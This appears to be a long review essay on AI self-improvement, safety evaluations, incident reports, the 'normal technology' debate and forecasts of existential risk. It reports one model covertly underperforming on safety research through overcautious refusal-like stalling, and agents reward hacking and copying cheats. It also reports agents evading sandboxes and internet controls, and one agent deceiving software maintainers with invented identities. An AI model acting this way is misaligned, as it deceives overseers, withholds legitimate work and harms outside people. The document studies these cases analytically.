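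In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best raised the early version's score on a safety audit to 65%, while the released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%. The audit covered only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the score on that same audit, so the result doesn't measure safety in general.

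In Chen and colleagues' study, an AI system helped shape a stronger successor, which is self-modification in the broad sense, and the change made the successor safer by the available measures. People who fear self-improvement expect safeguards to fall behind as models advance. The results suggest that agents could also speed up work on safeguards, at least against faults that people already know how to measure.

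The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitoring program flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent reran an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of the cheats became a reported method. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward might.

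### Judging research that has no score

In both experiments, the agents had a numerical score that showed whether they had succeeded. Much research has no such score, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety work could go badly wrong there. Even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, their work may contain systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers may then release a system mistakenly believing it is safe.

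*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of this, the ability to recognise a promising idea. Experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt strongly about their choice, and estimated that another experienced researcher would agree with the result 77% of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

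That is barely distinguishable from guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would get at least 55 (60%) right about one time in 25.

TASTE measures agreement with people, and people may be wrong about which research will succeed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing models' proposals with what researchers later published. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on literature published through 2025. The proposals shared many topics and methods with the papers of 2026, but rarely the same concrete plans. In blind reviews of both, experts thought the models' ideas fell furthest short of the papers on chance of success. They gave the lowest marks to ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests these were poor ideas rather than good ones people had missed.

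These results make a runaway improvement look less likely in the near future than the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores might suggest. Agents make fast progress when a computer can score every attempt, but someone must choose what to measure and which large project should get a month of computing time. If people remain better at making these choices, their judgement will limit the pace of improvement, as the experiments did in the 100-day project example. That limit might not last, and a company could also hand these decisions to its models before they were good at making them.

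### How well agents work alone

AISI found that in late 2023 the best models almost never completed programming tasks that would take a person an hour, but by mid-2025 they completed more than 40% of them. By November 2026, models had taken on a much larger task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. The model directed more than 1,000 other agents for eight days and produced a system that starts up on a laptop. Because this was a demonstration by the model's maker, it is evidence of what the model can do but not of how often it succeeds. On a benchmark of ordinary business tasks, Fable 5.2 scored about 51%, and the best model reported in the same article scored about 54%.

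One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes an informal trial of the same model. Its author asked the model to start a business that would take him no more than 20 minutes a month. The model considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sellers, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments for the first issues. He found the model close to expert level in many tasks and well below it in parts of others.

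Agents can therefore work with a high degree of autonomy on some kinds of tasks, but not reliably on others. These gaps limit how far an agent could improve AI by itself. They are less reassuring about safeguards, because an agent can do damage without being good at every kind of work.

Autonomy matters most to Asimov's analogy when an agent meets an obstacle that people put there on purpose. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the systems it had permission to use. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI adds for public use, did so 48% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. The first result supports the argument that agents may treat a boundary as another obstacle to get round, while the second suggests that developers can train much of this out of a model, or at least out of its behaviour in that test.

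### Hidden underperformance on safety research

In August 2026, however, OpenAI staff noticed that the same GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions, adding needless preliminary steps and reporting obstacles that did not exist, mostly when they asked it to help with safety research. One researcher's project stalled for days until he switched to another model. OpenAI published its investigation on November 4 as "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks".

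*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that investigators made pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. They changed only the names, comments and documentation, so one version looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on making AI more capable. They used a hidden list of criteria to measure how much of the work the model did. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed practically no difference.

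The investigators then removed, one kind after another, the runs in which something in the model's answer or written reasoning might explain the gap.

| Runs included | Gap in completed work |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without a stated intention to hold back help secretly | 4.7 points |
| Also without any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 points |

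Most of the gap came from runs where the model expressed some doubt about the task but neither refused nor wrote that it would hold back. Someone checking its reasoning for signs of a plot would have found few. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's admission that its monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

People interpret this differently. In a comment that thezvi reprints, Soares calls it a surprise that shows developers have no idea what is going on inside their models, and says it is a reason to back off. Marcus Williams of OpenAI prefers a simpler explanation, that the model treats the tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. Some safety research does look dubious out of context, such as training a model to evade a monitor.

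The gap grew by half when the investigators added an instruction to be careful. We would expect this if the model were too cautious, but have no particular reason to expect it if the model wanted to obstruct safety research. OpenAI also found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was trying to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release, though OpenAI could not rule out motives that were missing from the written reasoning.

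The gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good answers, and it widened to six points by the end. At least one automatic grader had rated hidden underperformance somewhat higher than open refusal or full help, but the investigators couldn't show that this caused the gap. In another experiment, they subtracted the effect of one set of training examples from the finished model and the gap disappeared, but they did not consider that a full explanation either.

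The model's ethical caution probably led it to do poor work and conceal the fact. As in Asimov's stories, a safeguard seems to have had an effect its designers did not foresee. Nobody at OpenAI intended this behavior, so it counts as misalignment, though it is not a step toward seizing power. It could still do harm if it slowed safety research while capability research went ahead, and if people took the model's failures as evidence that a safety method did not work.

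### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, and a model that behaves well alone may not behave well in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents received programming problems that each had one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. They were told not to cheat and could report the fault instead. Vaid varied what the agents saw of their teammates' work. The figures below are from several experiments with the same OpenAI model.

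| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in nearly every case | 34% |

The model and the rule were the same in every row, so a test of single agents would have missed most of the problem. Vaid suggests that agents copied the cheat because the label "accepted" works as permission and because the cheat showed them how to pass a test that no honest program could pass. There is evidence for both. Adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat.

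Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on new work in the same conversation. On a second problem, where their teammates' record was empty, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record from the start. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Part of that difference may come from the problems, since if one agent is tempted to cheat on a problem, its neighbours probably are too. The experiments with a planted record are stronger evidence about cause because Vaid controlled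 what each agent saw.

Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents in the networks obeyed the rule. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. One leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns against using this result to rank companies, because in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

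tbreak describes a similar outcome in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). After a group of agents had solved 37 problems honestly, one found a way to make false proofs pass the automatic check, and the group used it to clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, and some of them audited the fakes or filed complaints, but they had no means of stopping the others.

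Vaid compares the agents with people, who also break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. This fits the suggestion that offices and governments are a better reference class for autonomous agents than knives and staircases. Some of the remedies are familiar too, such as an audit or a warning from a colleague. However, most of these teams consisted of copies of one model with the same weaknesses, unlike the mix of people in an office.

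### What a staged test can miss

The way researchers design these tests affects the results. Vaid's problems had no honest route to a passing score, and in most of the experiments researchers had planted the first cheat. Agents may face less temptation in ordinary work. But the artificial set-up could also make agents look better than they are. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had made up.

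A larger difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. Transformer reports that references to possible evaluation appeared much more often in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found its own tests less useful as a result. This makes Astra's 0% score in OpenAI's test of boundaries weaker evidence, though it does not show that the score was false.

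Models can also hide their abilities. AISI confirmed that some will deliberately perform badly if a person tells them to, subtly enough to deceive automatic monitors. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for cases of a model doing this unprompted. It found none, though in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently. This kind of search assumes that models write down their intentions, which is becoming less safe to assume. OpenAI found that Astra models, when testers told them to, could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, even though they broke safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol.

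None of these experiments combined the three features. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its tools inside a closed system and had no reason to leave it. The agents in RepliBench attempted separate steps of replication and did not improve themselves. Predicting a catastrophe from these results requires assuming that the abilities will grow, that one system will have them all at once, and that it will use them against people. Researchers can test the first assumption with each new model, but to test the second they would have to build something close to the system they fear and rely on its containment.

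Staged tests also tend to find the faults that somebody thought to look for. For example, OpenAI built its matched tasks only after its staff saw Astra fail in their daily work.

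## Records of AI systems at work

OpenAI's staff noticed Astra's poor work on safety research because they were using the model every day. Everyday use like this also provides evidence about whether AI resembles earlier inventions. If it does, AI should spread at about the same pace as they did, people should be able to find and fix its faults, and most of its improvement should come from human work.

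### The case for a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for continuity in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They mean that AI is a tool, which people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they call electricity and the internet normal technologies too. They reject the idea that AI is "an agent in determining its future", a position close to Asimov's.

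Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the world, as electricity did. They distinguish between methods, applications and adoption. Researchers improve the methods, such as language models, companies use them to build applications, and people and organisations then have to adopt the applications. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, Narayanan gives an AI code editor as an example of an application, and individuals making simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption. Methods can improve quickly while adoption stays slow, because a model that does well on tests may still make a poor product, and organisations take a long time to change how they work.

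In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers had reached 20% of adults three years after they went on the mass market. AI adoption looked faster, but a chatbot can be free, whereas computers were expensive.

A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects to the comparison with computers, arguing that social media, search engines and smartphones are closer to AI and spread within years. It adds that a survey of adults leaves out use by businesses and probably misses the heaviest individual users.

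Both objections are reasonable, and the survey is more than two years old, but its figures still count against predictions that AI would transform most workplaces almost at once. However, they are averages over the whole population, and use is far heavier inside the companies that build AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. Slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent a developer from using AI to build a more capable and more dangerous system, so national figures are better evidence about jobs and productivity than about extinction.

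Share prices are also weak evidence about the risk of human extinction. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who think AI is a normal technology prefer market indicators to the opinions of people in the industry. Investors have money at stake, but share prices reflect expected profits, and an investor who bet on extinction could not collect if it happened.

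### Slow spread and difference in kind

*AI is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the pace of change, at least for the labour market of 2035. It mainly objects that slow adoption reflects how institutions work, and that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any before it. Earlier technologies helped people act on the world with their own minds, the essay adds, whereas AI can do some of the thinking itself. It also argues that if past mistakes in predicting discontinuity were enough to rule one out now, no change could ever be greater than those before it.

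The logic is sound, but it shows only that slow adoption leaves the question open. The essay still needs evidence that AI's ability to think makes it harder to control. For this, it uses chess to dispute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. After Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer, but by about 2013 the person was adding nothing.

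Narayanan and Kapoor accept the example but attribute it to the importance of speed in chess. They think that in many other areas people already do nearly as well as the randomness of the world allows. The essay replies that slowness was not what held people back in predicting protein shapes, where they had stalled at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. AlphaFold's result is a good reason to doubt that human performance is the limit in science, but it is less relevant to whether AI could outwit the people supervising it, which depends more on skills such as persuasion.

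In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor returned to their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They describe it as a worldview opposed to the superintelligence worldview, and say each can seem almost tautological to the people who hold it. They found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won readers over, since the thesis was never about one model. By the same reasoning, one impressive model can't refute it. Critics complain that predictions of doom can't be tested, and this complaint partly applies to a worldview this broad. But parts of it can be tested, including the claim that people can control AI by ordinary means.

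Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further observation might settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements then resolved the uncertainty. Measurement can't resolve a 10% risk of nuclear war in the same way, because that risk depends on how events unfold. *AI is not normal technology* argues that the risk from AI is more like the risk of war, since it depends on billions of decisions about how to use AI and on how people attack and misuse it. Both descriptions fit part of the problem. Nobody can measure decisions that people have not yet made, but people can observe whether today's agents respect the limits set for them.

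### An agent that deceived strangers

In July 2026 a routine AISI test of hacking ability led to behaviour nobody had planned. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. The institute had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability.

One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them to run harmful programs. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

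The institute had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. Most of the actions were part of a single line of activity, so 21% is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take unauthorised actions elsewhere.

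Several facts support the view that faults surface early and people repair them. The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has since tightened control of internet access, begun introducing monitoring that can block an agent while it works, and added checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. These checks matter because some instructions had been wrong, which made it appear to agents that they could succeed only by going beyond the task.

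Other facts support the view that AI systems respond to safeguards. A maintainer's code review is a safeguard, and the agent responded to it by using false identities and then hiding what it had done, which a faulty valve can't do to an inspector. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. Wrong instructions don't explain everything, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had all they needed to solve the task properly. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

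AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. If the agent thought the maintainer was invented, its lies are weaker evidence that it would deceive people it knew to be real. AISI had also not told the agent to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well.

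Other tests had gone wrong that summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that case, the fault harmed people outside the laboratory before it came to light. Claude models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents. Anthropic says that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but that a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Those incidents are weaker evidence of disregard for limits, because the models had been misinformed about where they were.

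### OpenAI's pause in September

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its most capable models on research computers wherever they could run programs or use tools that reached the internet, then gradually restored this work. Fortune (2026) reported in August that under a new OpenAI rule, automatic monitors were to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff had to pause the run if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

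The rule failed about a month later, on September 20. An agent in training was supposed to identify the writer of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), when its searches turned up nothing useful, the agent guessed which public test the question came from and looked for the answer in a copy of that test. When this didn't work, it tried to reach an outside chatbot, but the company's controls blocked the request. The agent then found a gap in the controls, checked that it worked by asking for the capital of France, and sent 18 more questions.

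The questions went to a public chatbot, and the published accounts mention no damage. But the run should have stopped automatically and did not, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. It closed the gap with blocking controls at two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model.

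Here too, people noticed a fault while it was harmless and made changes. OpenAI also required further security testing before the pause could end. The new blocking controls should make another escape harder, but would not by themselves help staff stop a run sooner.

The agent's behaviour also fits the comparison with a person walking along a fence in search of a gap. When it met one barrier, it looked for another way through and found one. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* notes that the training already penalised this behaviour correctly. The penalty had not yet prevented it, though it might have done so later, since training works by correcting mistakes. OpenAI's written safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, which is the kind of error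 that Ord and colleagues allow for when they add the chance that a safety argument is flawed.

The best example of repair comes from OpenAI, which had given staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's usual tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. Engineers improve aircraft and pressure cookers in much the same way.

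The incidents are consistent with both views, because a fault can surface early and still come from an agent that responds to safeguards. They show that the ordinary controls Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as code review, monitoring and restricted access, have so far been enough to keep the harm small. They also show that a repair may not last. An engineer who has fixed a valve can expect it to stay fixed, but after OpenAI tightened its controls in August, another agent found a gap in September. The dispute over whether people get only one try with superintelligence is partly about whether they will keep finding such faults in time. The incidents can't settle the dispute, because the agents involved were far too weak.

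### Who writes the code

*AI is not normal technology* says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 90% of its own code. This is self-modification in the broad sense, but the share of code is a poor measure of self-improvement, because an agent can write nearly all the lines while a person decides what to build, rejects several attempts and finds the crucial mistake.

OpenAI has published a more informative measure, which is how often agents complete research tasks by themselves.

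| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rates at least doubled in seven months, but agents still failed at more than half the tasks. Results also varied with the kind of work: agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research.

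Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real work is messier. Naam finds that the length of task agents could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied. This supports the expectation of a gap between methods and useful applications, even in the laboratories that develop the methods. It doesn't show that progress is slow compared with other technologies.

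### The fall in pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released a record of how its models had improved since 2022. It concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next small piece of text in a huge collection. Researchers measure the errors with a number called the loss:

loss = −(average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model had given to the piece of text that actually came next. A perfect predictor would always give it a probability of 1, and its loss would be 0. The losses below come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which used the company's own program code as the text. The middle column converts each loss into a typical probability (strictly, a geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

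| Loss | Typical probability given to the right text | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further new abilities, which nobody can yet name |

Small changes in loss have accompanied large changes in ability. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, so loss is less useful as a warning.

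*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

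In a footnote, OpenAI attributes this acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, although people would expect a similar acceleration if AI had begun to improve itself. OpenAI adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The post also forecasts that AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

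Outside evidence supports OpenAI's explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that the company's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also struggled to scale up its pretraining in the years before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less computing power in pretraining than the model before it, partly because companies did not have enough chips.

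A delay like this can make steady research look like a sudden acceleration. Suppose a company's researchers make discoveries each year that would lower the loss by 0.05, but the company cannot use them for two years. If it then applies the whole backlog within six months, the graph of the loss will be flat for two years and then fall at a rate of 0.2 a year, even though the researchers never sped up. gw treats something like this as the default explanation, but is not sure that it is true.

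The figure of seven also compares the recent fall with an unusually slow period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that the loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later stages of training made the models much more useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A loss falling seven times as fast therefore doesn't mean that AI overall is improving seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph may be partly an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little text to measure on.

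### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Stronger evidence of self-improvement comes from Anthropic, whose internal data METR spent 11 weeks examining. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its AI at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without that help.

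METR concluded that more computing power did not explain the acceleration. It accepted that a burst of hiring or a research breakthrough could have started it, but did not think either could have sustained it for so long. Part of the evidence was a graph of test scores that became about twice as steep around October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the pace has changed lastingly once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, although someone looking only at its released models can still argue that there was a single jump.

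A graph showing faster AI progress doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress had already accelerated by 90% in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, so a new method may have been enough to cause it. METR's figure of 80% must therefore rest on more than the graph, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version, including most of what METR found convincing, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important number.

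OpenAI and METR don't contradict each other, because they studied different companies and used different measures. If METR is right, AI now contributes far more to its own development than a lathe does to making better lathes. For the feedback model to hold, each gain in ability must also speed up research enough to make the next gain come sooner. A single doubling of the pace could come from that process or from a one-time benefit of good programming tools.

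### What the records leave out

Nearly all these records come from organisations that chose what to publish. A company may want to hide an embarrassing failure, or to advertise how powerful its models are. OpenAI hesitated to release its loss figures because they would help competitors. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because Anthropic had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Ordinary businesses have even less reason to report that an agent broke their rules.

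The published incidents are also few, and they include only those that somebody detected. To check how many it had missed, Anthropic searched transcripts of its tests for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare, but the review relied on one version of Claude to recognise misconduct by another, and the search would have missed any incident without those signs.

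The records also lack comparison groups. Nobody gave human security testers the July challenge, with the same faulty instructions and open internet access, to see how many would deceive a stranger. Professionals would probably do so less often than the agents, since they could lose their jobs or go to prison, but without a count nobody can say how much worse the agents were.

METR could not observe Anthropic working without AI, so it had to estimate how fast the company would have gone. In a review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR (2026) found that a survey of how employees used the company's model was weak evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty people have in answering such surveys accurately. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best programming agents for three months, and the median answer was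 30% of their team's computing power. This shows how much they value the agents, but not how much faster they work with them. To measure that, a company could choose projects at random to go without AI for a few months, but it might fall behind rivals that kept using theirs.

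## What experts, forecasters and the public judge

Past incidents can't show how dangerous future AI systems will be, so researchers have also asked people what they expect. If AI is unlike other dangers, people who compare them might single it out. But their answers are good evidence about AI only if they reflect more than fear or habit.

### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues studied why people fear some technologies more than others that kill far more people. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Risk experts ranked motor vehicles first and nuclear power twentieth. Only the experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each year.

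Slovic brought this research together in *Perception of risk* (1987). People had rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as whether the danger is voluntary and whether scientists understand it. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so Slovic could summarise most of them with two scales:

- **Dread:** people feel that they cannot control the hazard, that it could kill many at once, and that those who bear the risk did not choose it.
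- **Unknown:** the hazard is new, people cannot see it, its effects take time to appear, and science does not yet understand it.

Bicycles scored low on both scales and nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both. Dread was the better predictor of fear. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Slovic also argued that an accident with a dreaded and poorly understood technology alarms people because they take it as a sign of worse to come. For example, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody but changed the nuclear industry.

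Asimov's remark that fear grows as control decreases fits these results, since lack of control is part of dread. The results also help explain why Americans tolerate the death toll from cars. Drivers choose to drive, feel in control, and are familiar with the risk of a crash.

AI would probably score high on both scales, though recent research offers only indirect evidence. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) analysed online posts by chatbot users. Posts about technical risk often contained words such as "control", "safety" and "rules", and described systems going beyond the limits users expected. Some writers compared people under a superior AI to livestock. One had tried repeatedly to reach a human at some institution, and feared a future at the "mercy of apathetic AI agents". These users seem to fear a loss of control, but people who post about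 their worries are not representative of the public.

Many surveys cover only AI, so they can't show whether people fear it more than other technologies. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), for example, had Americans rate from 1 to 7 how much various outcomes worried them, including children preferring robots to other children as friends.

Fear of AI shouldn't be dismissed as a case of dread, because a technology that people can't control and that could kill many at once is more dangerous, other things being equal. If people ranked hazards only by yearly deaths, nuclear war would have come last in every year since 1945. Slovic found wisdom as well as error in the public's fears.

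### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked 169 people to estimate the likelihood of these dangers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate, biology or existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about politics and economics over periods of up to two years.

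Participants first made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers offered money for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, since millions live in remote places and people would defend themselves. Others answered that an AI system might improve itself until it found a way, and that it would need to succeed only once.

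The table gives the median chance of extinction by 2100. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The experts' figures for nuclear war and engineered pathogens come from a blog, Wash Park Prophet (2023).

| Cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |

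The organisers asked about pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, because their funders worried that a discussion might spread dangerous information.

Both groups ranked AI first. The superforecasters' column is better for comparing dangers, because the same people judged all of them. In the other column, AI experts gave the AI figure and nuclear experts gave the nuclear figure, so part of the gap may come from differences between the two sets of experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, participants who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pathogens and nuclear weapons, possibly because some people think the world is more fragile than others do.

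The superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. But they gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a smaller catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, compared with about 2% for AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggests this may be because a nuclear war would leave survivors in bunkers and on remote islands, while AI could deliberately hunt them down. If the forecasters reasoned this way, they set AI apart because of its autonomy.

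Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried the others were. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when their predictions won't be checked soon. This applies to sceptics' long-range predictions too.

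The 3% is also a poor guide to what AI scientists in general believed, because the experts were an unusual group. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only some of the participants.

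### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, and experts had given it an 8.6% chance. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

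By contrast, the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected machines to capture at least 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was about 10,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. People with accurate short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest.

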